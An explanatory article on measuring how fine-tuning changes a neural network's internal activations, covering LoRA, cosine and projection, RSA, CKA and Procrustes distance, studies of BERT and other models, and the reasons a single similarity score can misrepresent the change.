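# Measuring task-specific directional change in neural network representations after fine-tuning

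## What changes inside a network when it is fine-tuned?

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing neural network to a narrower task or a new style of behaviour. Developers supply examples or rewards for the task, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Tests can show that the model's outputs have changed. The numbers it computes on the way to those outputs change too, and researchers measure that internal change to find out whether training added a new ability or redirected an old one. The measurements also matter for safety monitors that work on a model's internal numbers, because an auditor who built one for the original model needs to know whether it still works on the fine-tuned version.

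### From an input to activations

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes another list from it. The list that a layer produces for a given input is called an activation. A list of *d* numbers is also a point in a space with *d* dimensions, so researchers describe activations using distances, angles and directions.

Most work on fine-tuning concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) explains how they work for readers from psychology. The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each of several dozen layers then computes a vector for every token position. A mechanism called attention lets the vector at one position draw on vectors at earlier positions, but not later ones. The model generates its answer from the final layer's vector at the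 last position. A 500-token prompt passing through 32 layers therefore produces 16,000 of these vectors, which are called activations.

The layers of a transformer add to the vector at each position and do not replace it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: the initial vector for the token plus the output of every layer so far. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, has a simplified formula for one step:

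next state = current state + attention output + MLP output

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is the part of a layer that processes each position separately. The formula leaves out details such as the rescaling of vectors between steps, but it shows two facts that matter for measurement. First, the stream has the same width at every layer of a given model, ranging from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Second, whatever a layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, so a change that fine-tuning makes in layer 5 can still be visible in layer 20.

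### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

In full fine-tuning, every weight may change. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the original weights as Φ₀ and the fine-tuned weights as Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ contains as many numbers as the model itself. For GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion weights, each new task meant storing another 175 billion numbers. Their alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves each original weight matrix W₀ as it was and trains two thin matrices alongside it: B, with *r* columns, and A, with *r* rows. For an input *x*, the adapted matrix then produces

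h = W₀x + BAx

The product BA has the same shape as W₀, but its output can vary along at most *r* directions. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with *r* = 8, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while the adapter adjusts 65,536. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough. Using a rank of four on two kinds of attention matrix, they cut the file for one adapted GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A small adapter can still change the activations in complex ways, because later layers process the altered vector through non-linear steps, which can spread the difference into many more than *r* directions.

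Fine-tuning methods also differ in their training signal. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) adapted four language models to mathematics and programming with several methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. A variant adds a penalty for departing from the original model's output probabilities. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model produces its own answers and is rewarded for those that pass an automatic check for correctness. The team also examined checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved partway through training.

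All four of their starting models had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions, so "base model" here means the network before the fine-tuning under study, whatever its earlier history.

### The same inputs, before and after

To compare a base model with its fine-tuned version, researchers run both on the same set of inputs and record the activations at the same layer and token position. They stack the base model's activations into a matrix X and the fine-tuned model's into a matrix Y, with one row per input and one column per coordinate. Corresponding rows of X and Y come from the same input. X is the base model's representation of those inputs at that layer.

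In an early comparison of this kind, *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, a 12-layer language model from Google, separately on three language tasks and compared each result with the original on the same 5,000 tokens. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) used 450 safe and unsafe prompts and averaged the activations over each prompt's last eight tokens. He gave every model the prompts as plain text, without the special markers that normally frame a chat, so that a base model and its successors processed the same tokens. Such choices limit what a comparison can find, since safe prompts alone, for example, would not show how a model's treatment of unsafe ones had changed.

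A full description of how X became Y includes the layer where the change occurs (and, in a language model, the token position), its direction, its size, and the inputs or task for which it holds. Direction matters because two changes of equal size can have opposite effects. One may move examples of a concept further from everything else, while the other moves them closer. Size is meaningful only relative to the length of the activations, since a movement of 3 units is large among activations of length 1 and negligible among activations of length 300. The change can also depend on the inputs. Merchant and colleagues found that fine-tuning altered BERT's representations of text from the training task's domain more than those of ordinary Wikipedia sentences, so an average over all kinds of text would have obscured the effect. A measurement is task-conditioned when it uses one task's inputs,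 labels or loss (the error that training tries to reduce).

Two widely used scores, representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA), each give a single number for how well the representations X and Y agree, but not the direction in which they differ.

### Projection and cosine

Measuring direction takes three operations from linear algebra. The dot product of two vectors multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results:

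u · v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d

The length of a vector, written ‖v‖, is the square root of its dot product with itself. The projection of an activation *x* onto a direction *w* is the signed distance that *x* reaches along *w*:

projection = (x · w) / ‖w‖

The projection of x = (3, 4) onto w = (1, 0) is 3, and it would be −3 if *w* pointed the other way. A directional change is the same projection applied to the difference between a row of Y and the matching row of X. It measures the signed amount of movement along a named direction.

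The cosine compares two directions and disregards their lengths:

cosine = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (1, 0) have a cosine of 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. Cosine does not depend on length, so an activation's length can change greatly during fine-tuning while the cosine between its old and new values is still 1. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a value of 0.7 there indicates a close relationship even though the angle is about 45 degrees.

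A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property, such as whether a request is harmful, from a model's activations. A linear probe computes *w* · *x* + *b*, where *x* is the activation vector, *w* is a vector of learned weights and *b* is a constant. The score depends only on the projection of *x* onto *w*, so, as Tsatsos points out, any movement of *x* perpendicular to *w* leaves the score unchanged. A representation can therefore move a long way without changing a particular probe's score.

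A transformer's residual stream usually contains a few coordinates with very large values, and these can dominate a cosine. In one family of models, Tsatsos found that the cosine between the same pair of directions ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts he used. He discarded these raw values and recomputed the cosines after dividing each coordinate, in both models, by its standard deviation in the base model.

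### When two models share coordinates

Subtracting X from Y makes sense only if column 7 plays the same role in both models, which the architecture does not ensure. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues observed that rotating the entire residual stream, and every weight matrix connected to it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tested this on a trained transformer with a slightly simplified rescaling step. Applying a random rotation throughout the network barely changed its prediction error, although every activation now had different coordinates.

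Fine-tuning mostly avoids this problem because the model starts with the base model's weights, so Y equals X exactly before the first training step. LoRA preserves this equality by setting B to zero at the start. Training then changes the weights in small steps, and with an adapter the original matrices remain in place, still tied to the old coordinates. A general rotation would also require a wholesale change to every matrix, which a low-rank adapter cannot make.

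Measurements mostly support this. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that after reinforcement learning, a model's activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's on the same prompt. After distillation, which here meant supervised fine-tuning on 800,000 examples that a stronger model helped produce, the cosine similarity was between 0.79 and 0.96. Despite this substantial change, probes for harmful requests that he had trained on four base models worked almost as well on the distilled versions without adjustment. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) contains a similar result for steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's activations while it runs. Vectors computed separately from a base model and its reasoning-tuned successor had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, and the base model's vector could make the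 successor backtrack in its reasoning.

Sparse autoencoders are networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned features. *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) found that autoencoders trained on a base model's residual stream mostly worked on its chat version too. They failed on Gemma v1 2B, a small Google model whose weights had changed unusually much between the two versions.

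With longer training, checkpoints of the same model can stop sharing coordinates. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, studied transformers that had the same architecture but started from different random weights, and found that their residual streams differed by what looked like a random rotation. He then compared two checkpoints from a single run of Pythia-70m, a small research model, at steps 3,000 and 143,000. An autoencoder trained on one checkpoint and applied to the other scored −0.86 on explained variance, where 1 is perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. After McCann fitted the best single rotation between the two sets of activations, the score rose to 0.73. Those checkpoints span nearly all of the model's original training, which is far longer than most fine-tuning. Between two late checkpoints of a much smaller model, an autoencoder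 scored at least 0.90 without any rotation.

Fine-tuning can act unevenly along a prompt, so the result of a test at one position may not apply at another. Laubrock studied two models that judged whether a human or an AI had written a text, and copied internal states between each model's checkpoints from before and after supervised fine-tuning. From the middle layers onward, copying the states at positions after the text transferred the change in the models' answers, but copying the states of the text itself did not. It is sensible to test for shared coordinates at the layer and position of interest rather than routinely fit a rotation, because the fit also removes any real rotation that fine-tuning produced.

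### Four points in a plane

To illustrate these distinctions, suppose that a layer with two coordinates gives four inputs the activations (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The first coordinate carries the task label, positive or negative, and the second carries the topic of the text, which is irrelevant to the task. Four imaginary rounds of fine-tuning each change the layer differently: one doubles the task coordinate, one halves it, one shifts every point by (3, 0), and one rotates every point 90 degrees anticlockwise.

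| Input | Task label | Topic | Base | Doubled | Halved | Shifted | Rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | positive | first | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (0.5, 1) | (4, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| B | positive | second | (1, −1) | (2, −1) | (0.5, −1) | (4, −1) | (1, 1) |
| C | negative | first | (−1, 1) | (−2, 1) | (−0.5, 1) | (2, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| D | negative | second | (−1, −1) | (−2, −1) | (−0.5, −1) | (2, −1) | (1, −1) |

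The coordinates under "Base" form X, and each of the last four columns is a possible Y. Doubling moves the positive inputs to the right and the negative inputs to the left, while the shift moves all four to the right by the same amount. Rotation moves each input to a different one of the same four corners. The second coordinate is then the task label, and the first is the topic with its sign reversed.

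Suppose the next layer outputs "positive" whenever the first coordinate is above zero. It labels all four inputs correctly in the base model and in the doubled and halved versions, though doubling widens the margin and halving narrows it. After the shift, it outputs "positive" for every input and mislabels C and D. After the rotation, it sorts the inputs by topic and mislabels A and D. Raising the threshold from 0 to 3 would fix the shifted network, and using the second coordinate instead of the first would fix the rotated one.

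## What do RSA and CKA measure, and what did they show about fine-tuning?

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA) compare how two models relate the same inputs to one another, so they don't require the models to share coordinates, as subtracting one model's activations from the other's does. For example, if the base model gives two film reviews nearly equal activations and a third review very different ones, researchers can check whether the fine-tuned model still groups the first two together, even if every coordinate now represents something different.

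Neuroscientists developed RSA to compare systems with no common coordinates, such as a brain region and a computer model. In their review *Representational geometry* (2013), Kriegeskorte and Kievit explain that a direct comparison would need a mapping between the two systems, such as from single neurons to model units. Such a mapping is hard to establish and generally takes a separate experiment. RSA avoids the need for a mapping by comparing two tables of dissimilarities, one from each system.

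### Representational similarity analysis

RSA has three steps:

1. Choose *n* inputs, run both models on them and record the activations at one layer, which gives the matrices X and Y.
2. For each model, compute the similarity or distance between every pair of inputs and enter the results in an *n* by *n* table.
3. List the entries above the diagonal of each table in the same order, and compute the Pearson correlation between the two lists.

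The upper triangle of the table is enough, because the diagonal only compares each input with itself and the lower half repeats the upper half. The Pearson correlation is 1 when the two lists rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relation.

The four-point example, with its task coordinate doubled, shows the arithmetic. The straight-line (Euclidean) distances between the inputs are:

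| Pair | Differs in | Base distance | Distance after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | topic | 2 | 2 |
| A–C | task label | 2 | 4 |
| A–D | both | 2.83 | 4.47 |
| B–C | both | 2.83 | 4.47 |
| B–D | task label | 2 | 4 |
| C–D | topic | 2 | 2 |

Pairs with different task labels move apart, while pairs that differ only in topic stay the same distance apart. The correlation between the two columns of distances is about 0.65. Using cosine similarity in step 2 gives about 0.69 for the same change, so an RSA score is hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports the pairwise measure.

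### Linear CKA

Goerttler and Obermayer (2022), in *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations*, describe RSA and CKA as two cases of one recipe: compare the inputs pairwise within each model, then compare the resulting tables. Linear CKA, the most common version, uses dot products for the pairwise comparison. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for neural networks and gave this formula:

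CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Before applying the formula, one subtracts each column's mean from that column. Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped, and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

The formula compares inputs as well as columns. XXᵀ is the table of dot products between every pair of inputs in the base model, and YYᵀ is the same table for the fine-tuned model. Kornblith and colleagues show that the numerator equals the sum of the products of matching entries in these two tables. Linear CKA is therefore the cosine between the tables, each written out as one long vector, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

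In the four-point example the columns already have a mean of zero. XᵀX has 4 and 4 on its diagonal, YᵀY has 16 and 4, YᵀX has 8 and 4, and all the other entries are zero. So

CKA = (8² + 4²) / (√(4² + 4²) × √(16² + 4²)) = 80 / (5.66 × 16.49) ≈ 0.86

The doubling that scored 0.65 with RSA scores 0.86 with CKA. Both scores are correct, but an RSA score from one study cannot be compared directly with a CKA score from another.

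Linear CKA stays the same when either representation is rotated or multiplied as a whole by a positive number. Kornblith and colleagues chose these properties because networks that start from different random weights can learn similar representations that differ by a rotation. They compared similarity measures on ten image networks with the same architecture but different starting weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another. With linear CKA, this was the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 15.1% for the best method based on canonical correlation. The advantage was much smaller in transformers, where every method they tried did reasonably well.

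This result made CKA a standard tool, but the test compared separately trained networks. CKA ignores rotations, which is seldom necessary when comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model and can hide a real change.

### Procrustes distance and SVCCA

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, made the case for an older measure, the orthogonal Procrustes distance. One centres the columns of both matrices, divides each matrix by its Frobenius norm so that both have the same overall size, and rotates or reflects Y until it lies as close as possible to X. The distance is the mismatch that remains. *Geometric Stability* (2026) has the computation for matrices with one row per input:

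ỸᵀX̃ = UΣVᵀ

R = UVᵀ

mismatch = ‖X̃ − ỸR‖²

The tildes mark the centred and rescaled matrices. The first line is a singular value decomposition, which factors a matrix into two orthogonal matrices, U and V, and a diagonal matrix Σ. R is the best rotation or reflection. In this squared form, the mismatch ranges from 0, when the two sets of points have the same shape, to 2. For the doubled layer in the example, no rotation improves the fit, and the mismatch is about 0.10.

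In tests on BERT, Ding and colleagues found that the Procrustes distance performed more consistently than CKA, which detected little except changes in a representation's largest components. Unlike RSA and CKA, Procrustes also produces a map, R, from one model's coordinates to the other's.

Older papers often use singular vector canonical correlation analysis, which Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *SVCCA*. The method keeps the directions that account for most of the variation in each representation, finds the combinations of those directions that correlate best across the two models, and averages the correlations.

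### BERT before and after fine-tuning

In 2020, Merchant and colleagues used RSA, along with other methods, to study where fine-tuning changes BERT on three tasks. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In SQuAD, it marks the words in a passage that answer a question. In dependency parsing, it identifies which other word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. For each task, they built a table of cosine similarities between tokens at every layer of the fine-tuned model and compared it with the original model's table for that layer. Each table covered 5,000 tokens, or about 12.5 million pairs. To average out random variation in training, they pre-trained BERT from scratch three times and fine-tuned every copy.

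On Wikipedia sentences, all three fine-tuned models stayed close to the original in the layers nearest the input and diverged from it in higher layers. The MNLI model changed least and still had an RSA score of 0.84 at the second-to-last layer. The SQuAD model resembled the original through layer 7 and then diverged steeply. The parsing model began to diverge at layer 4 or 5.

Larger changes near the output may have nothing to do with the task. Merchant and colleagues note that training may simply affect the layers closest to the loss most. Goerttler and Obermayer found that early layers also changed less than late ones in a small image network trained from random weights. They advise comparing a small change in early layers with the change under another training set-up before interpreting it. The differences between BERT's three tasks are better evidence of task-specific change than the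 increase toward the output that all three share, because the architecture and starting weights were the same each time.

Merchant and colleagues also trained probes on the activations to test what information the changed layers had gained or lost, which RSA could not show. The probes tried to recover eight kinds of linguistic information, including parts of speech, the phrases in a sentence and which expressions refer to the same thing. No probe score fell by as much as three points out of 100 after fine-tuning. For comparison, scores varied by about 0.7 points between fine-tuning runs, and a BERT with random weights scored between 6 and 41 points below the original. The parsing model had the largest gain, 4.4 points on identifying phrases. It also improved on a separate probe for the structure of the parse tree from about layer 5 onward, roughly where its RSA score had started to fall.

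So a drop in similarity at layer 5 accompanied better access to syntax, at least in the parsing model. The MNLI and SQuAD models kept most of their linguistic information despite the changes in their upper layers. Other researchers had found that models fine-tuned on such tasks often rely on shortcuts, such as words shared between two sentences. Merchant and colleagues suggest that the models still contain the linguistic information but do not always use it to produce their answers.

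Probes do not show whether the changes were necessary for a task, so the team also intervened in training. In one experiment they froze the lower layers, which kept their similarity to the base model at exactly 1, and fine-tuned only the rest. In another they removed the upper layers and fine-tuned what remained.

| Task | Where RSA found divergence | Result of freezing lower layers | Layers sufficient after removing the top |
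|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | mainly the last layers | little loss unless the last two layers were frozen too | about 3 |
| SQuAD | after layer 7 | clear loss when three or fewer layers could change | about 5 |
| Dependency parsing | from layer 4 or 5 | faster loss than on the other tasks | more than for the other tasks |

The three tasks fall in the same order in every column, which is good support for the RSA profile. The parsing result is still odd, because earlier probes had recovered much of a sentence's syntax from BERT without fine-tuning. Merchant and colleagues guess that building a whole parse tree takes several layers, but they did not test this.

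These profiles come from Wikipedia sentences. Fine-tuning changed BERT's representations less on these sentences than on text from the task itself. For the MNLI and SQuAD models, this was true even when the task examples were not in the training data. Measuring similarity only on task examples might therefore have overstated how much fine-tuning changed the upper layers on other text.

Merchant and colleagues acknowledged that RSA could establish little without the other experiments. It can pick up signals in the activations that don't affect the model's behaviour, and it doesn't measure whether a change matters for the task. They used probes to draw conclusions about linguistic knowledge, and froze and removed layers to determine which changes the tasks needed.

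### What a large drop can mean

Goerttler and Obermayer used CKA to study fine-tuning in image networks, and one of their experiments gives a reason not to treat a large drop in similarity as a sign of learning. They trained a small network to classify photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten categories. Then they fine-tuned it on 5,000 new photographs from the same dataset, replacing increasing proportions of the correct labels with random ones. The more random the labels were, the more the representation changed. It changed most when all the labels were random and the network could learn only which label went with which picture. The final representations were closer to those of the untrained network than to those of the pre-trained one. Goerttler and Obermayer conclude that the network had unlearned structure that was no longer useful.

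A CKA score can therefore fall whether a network gains a skill or loses one. The researchers could tell which had happened in this experiment because they had set the labels themselves and had the untrained network as a second point of comparison.

### Blocks of similar layers

CKA can also compare layers within a single model. In *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021) fine-tuned three successors of BERT (RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA) on twelve language tasks. They computed CKA between every pair of layers, using the activations of the marker token that feeds the model's final classifier.

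Before fine-tuning, ALBERT's layers were gradually less similar the farther apart they were. After fine-tuning on one of the tasks, they formed two blocks, roughly the first 10 layers and the last 14, with high similarity within each block and low similarity between them. Only the early block still resembled any layers of the original model. Two fine-tuning runs with different random seeds produced similar late blocks. Phang and colleagues found the same pattern on nearly every task in RoBERTa and ALBERT, but not in ELECTRA, which had a different pre-training task.

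If the late layers all hold nearly the same representation, most of them may contribute little. Phang and colleagues tested this by passing the activation from an intermediate layer straight to the classifier, with no further training. RoBERTa scored 95.5 on a set of restaurant and business reviews without its top four layers, against 96.1 for the full model. ELECTRA did very badly after losing almost any number of layers, as its lack of blocks of similar layers had suggested. Even a newly trained classifier performed poorly on intermediate activations from the original, untuned models, so fine-tuning had changed the intermediate layers in ways that mattered for the task.

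This complicates the interpretation of BERT's freezing experiments, in which changing a few top layers was enough for MNLI. The two studies do not contradict each other, because the models and most of the tasks differ. But freezing experiments show only which layers are sufficient to change. When every layer is trainable, fine-tuning may make the main changes in earlier layers and leave the top layers to pass the result along.

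### Reporting drift from the base model

Researchers now use this family of scores mostly to report how far a language model has drifted from its base model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) asked why models forget less of their prior knowledge after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. They took models that had reached similar accuracy on a new task by each method and compared their representations with the base model's on random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the task. They measured similarity with CKNNA, a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are among each other's nearest neighbours in both models. Similarity to the base model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

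With accuracy matched and the inputs held fixed, that gap is convincing evidence that the two methods disturb a model's general representations to different degrees, but weaker evidence about what causes forgetting. In a smaller experiment with image networks, Shenfeld and colleagues tested which measurements predicted how much a network forgot. The distance activations had moved explained about 55% of the variation, while the change in the network's output probabilities on the new task explained 96%. The same amount of activation change could also go with different amounts of forgetting, depending on the training method.

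Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, applied ordinary linear CKA to published pairs of base and fine-tuned models. In the largest, OLMo2-32B, the score stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and ended at about 0.94. Zhao and colleagues call this a sharp drop, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues treat a score of 0.94 in their own study as a sign that a model has stayed close to its base. Both readings make sense within their own studies, because Zhao and colleagues are comparing the score with earlier layers, and Shenfeld and colleagues are comparing it with another training method. The two values are hardly comparable with each other because the studies used different scores, models and inputs.

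Raw CKA does not reliably give unrelated representations a score of zero. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the score expected by chance rises with the number of coordinates relative to the number of inputs. Two unrelated representations can therefore get a substantial score when the layer is wide and there are only a few hundred prompts. The paper recommends shuffling the rows of one representation matrix many times, so that its inputs no longer match the other's, and recomputing CKA after each shuffle. The shuffled scores show how much similarity would arise by chance, and only the part of the original score above that level counts as agreement between the models.

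## Why can a similarity score not say how a network changed?

The four-point layer shows how much a single RSA or CKA score leaves out. The table gives the scores for four imaginary rounds of fine-tuning, each of which leaves the next layer's rule unchanged.

| Change to the layer | The network's answers | CKA | RSA on Euclidean distance | RSA on cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task coordinate doubled | all correct, wider margin | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
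| Task coordinate halved | all correct, narrower margin | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Every point shifted by (3, 0) | C and D wrong | 1 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Every point rotated 90 degrees | A and D wrong | 1 | 1 | 1 |

CKA and distance-based RSA give perfect similarity to the base model for the two networks that now mislabel half their inputs, and lower similarity for the two that still label every input correctly. The example is contrived, but every row follows from a general property of the scores.

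### Gains and losses look alike

Halving the task coordinate gives the layer the same shape as doubling the topic coordinate, apart from overall size, which affects neither score. Both calculations also treat the two coordinates alike, so halving the task coordinate gives the same score as doubling it. The scores are also symmetric. Swapping X and Y in the CKA formula doesn't change the result, so if a model learned a distinction in one round of training and lost it in the next, both rounds would get the same score.

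No other formula computed from X and Y alone would solve this problem. Suppose the task had been to classify the topic, and the positive or negative label had been irrelevant. Doubling the first coordinate would then add irrelevant variation instead of separating the classes. But X and Y would contain the same numbers as before, so any such formula would give the same score. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher needs more information, such as the labels, the task's loss or the next layer's weights.

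### Rotations and shifts

If a rotation R acts on every activation in X, the table of dot products that linear CKA uses becomes

(XR)(XR)ᵀ = XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ

because a rotation matrix multiplied by its transpose is the identity. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) gives this derivation and explains two other invariances: centring removes a constant shift, and dividing by the size of the tables removes a uniform change of scale. Stretching some directions more than others does generally alter the score, as *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) shows. Euclidean distances also survive rotations and shifts, since adding the same vector to two points leaves the gap between them as it was.

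Cosine similarity measures angles from the origin, so a constant shift does affect it. In the base layer, A and C are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. After the shift, all four activations point in roughly the same direction, the cosine of A and C rises to 0.98, and the RSA score falls to 0.35. Fine-tuned language models do show constant shifts, but an RSA study can detect them only if it uses a pairwise measure that shifts affect, such as cosine, and leaves the activations uncentred.

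A later layer can undo a rotation or shift by adjusting its own weights, but when comparing a model with its fine-tuned version, we also need to know whether the later layers did so. The Procrustes distance has the same limits. It is zero for the shifted and rotated layers, and it is the same for halving as for doubling. Researchers can keep the information that the distance loses by also reporting the two means and the rotation matrix R from its calculation.

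### One number for all inputs and directions

Suppose an auditor uses 1,000 prompts to compare a model before and after fine-tuning, and the model's activations changed on only 10 of them. Those 10 prompts appear in 19,900 of the million entries in the table of dot products, or about 2%. If their activations are of ordinary length, the score will fall only slightly even if fine-tuning rearranged them completely.

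CKA also gives far more weight to directions in which the activations vary widely. If the topic coordinate of the four points is instead 10 or −10, and fine-tuning sets the task coordinate to zero for every input, the layer loses all information about the task, yet CKA is 0.99995. Ding and colleagues trace this insensitivity to the squares in the formula. When two representations vary along the same directions by different amounts, CKA depends on the squares of those amounts, so the directions with the most variation dominate. The Procrustes distance uses the amounts themselves. In this example it is about 0.01, which shows the change more clearly but is still small.

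Small changes are hard to detect even in the main directions, because CKA falls roughly in proportion to the square of the change. In the original four-point layer, stretching the task coordinate by 10% lowers CKA to 0.9955, and a 1% stretch lowers it only to 0.99995. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), a study of how instructions at the start of a prompt alter a model's activations, derives a general bound of this form.

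One can convert a score back into an amount of change. *AttnDiff* (2026) writes the two centred tables as vectors *u* and *v*, each rescaled to length 1, which gives

1 − CKA = ½‖u − v‖²

A CKA of 0.98 therefore means that the two rescaled tables differ by 20% of their length. At 0.94, the score Zhao and colleagues found near the output of OLMo2-32B, they differ by about 35%. These figures make high scores less reassuring, but they don't measure how the difference affects the model's answers. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) also describes CKA's values as lacking intuitive meaning. Its alternative is to join the first part of one network to the last part of another and test how well the combination works.

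A similarity score also depends on the inputs used to compute it, so it describes two models only on those inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) tested whether similarities between models on one dataset carry over to another. The models' training objective was a main influence on whether they did, and architecture and size mattered less.

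### Lowering the score without changing the answers

A few extreme inputs can have the opposite effect to the 10 prompts in the audit. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, took a set of activations, moved some of them a distance *c* in one direction and compared the result with the original. They proved that as *c* grows, linear CKA approaches

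ρ/(1 − ρ) × (‖m‖² / s) × √D

Here ρ is the share of inputs in one of the two groups (moved or unmoved), *m* is that group's mean activation in the original set, *s* is the average squared length of all activations, and *D* estimates how many directions the activations vary in. The formula does not include the direction of the movement.

Suppose only input A moves in the four-point layer, up along the topic coordinate. Then ρ is 1/4, ‖m‖² and *s* are both 2, and *D* is 2, so CKA approaches 0.47 as A moves farther. The next layer uses only the first coordinate, so all four answers stay correct however far A moves. With 10,000 inputs, ρ/(1 − ρ) for a single point is about 0.0001, so one outlier that moves far enough can bring the score close to zero.

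Davari and colleagues confirmed this on a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. They recorded the activations of its last hidden layer for 10,000 images, then shifted the activations of one whole class in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and shifted activations quickly fell to 0, although a single linear classifier still classified both versions with over 90% accuracy.

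They also retrained the network to reproduce its original outputs while matching a chosen pattern of CKA scores between its layers. The original network was 85.9% accurate. Accuracy was 85.5% after they made all of its layers highly similar to one another, and 85.4% after they made them dissimilar. They also made the grid of scores resemble a Christmas tree, with almost no loss of accuracy. In the network with similar layers, training had moved a group of images from a single class away from the rest, much as in the theorem.

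Ordinary fine-tuning does not optimise a CKA score, and Davari and colleagues say the problematic changes may never arise in many applications. They advise most caution when researchers don't know or control how a model was produced, as with models downloaded from the internet. But one of these changes, moving the representations of a single class of inputs, isn't especially unusual. Fine-tuning a model to refuse a certain kind of request could plausibly cause it.

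Noise can also lower the score. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes two representations that are identical except for strong random noise added to one of them in irrelevant directions. CKA then falls to the order of √(k/P), where *k* is the number of directions in the noiseless representation and *P* is the number of inputs. With 10 directions and 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.1.

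### The same function with different similarity tables

A network can compute the same outputs from differently arranged activations. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analysed a two-layer linear network, which turns an input *x* into W₂W₁x. Suppose W₁ is replaced with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix. Q⁻¹ and Q cancel, so every output stays the same, but each hidden activation *h* becomes Qh. Unless Q is a rotation or reflection, the hidden layer's similarity table will generally change. Conversely, changing only W₂ alters the outputs but not the hidden activations.

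Similarly, in the four-point example, if the next layer halved its weights on the doubled first coordinate, the network would compute exactly what it did before the doubling, but CKA would still be 0.86.

Braun and colleagues also trained a non-linear network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits. They then adjusted its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants. The adjustment did not change the network's predicted label for any image in the training set.

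Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, extended the theory to non-linear networks with one hidden layer. Their main case covers ReLU neurons, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. Three kinds of edit can change the similarity table of such a layer while preserving the network's function:

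- Multiply a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number.
- Duplicate a neuron and split its outgoing weights between the copies.
- Add a neuron whose outgoing weights are zero.

With enough extra neurons, these edits can produce almost any RSA score. If the number of inputs is at most one more than the number of input dimensions, the correlation with any reference table can usually be brought arbitrarily close to 1 or −1 without changing the network's function. Guaranteeing this for 100 inputs can require 4,949 neurons beyond the minimum. The guarantee is also about which networks could exist, whereas fine-tuning starts from one particular network and seldom moves far from it.

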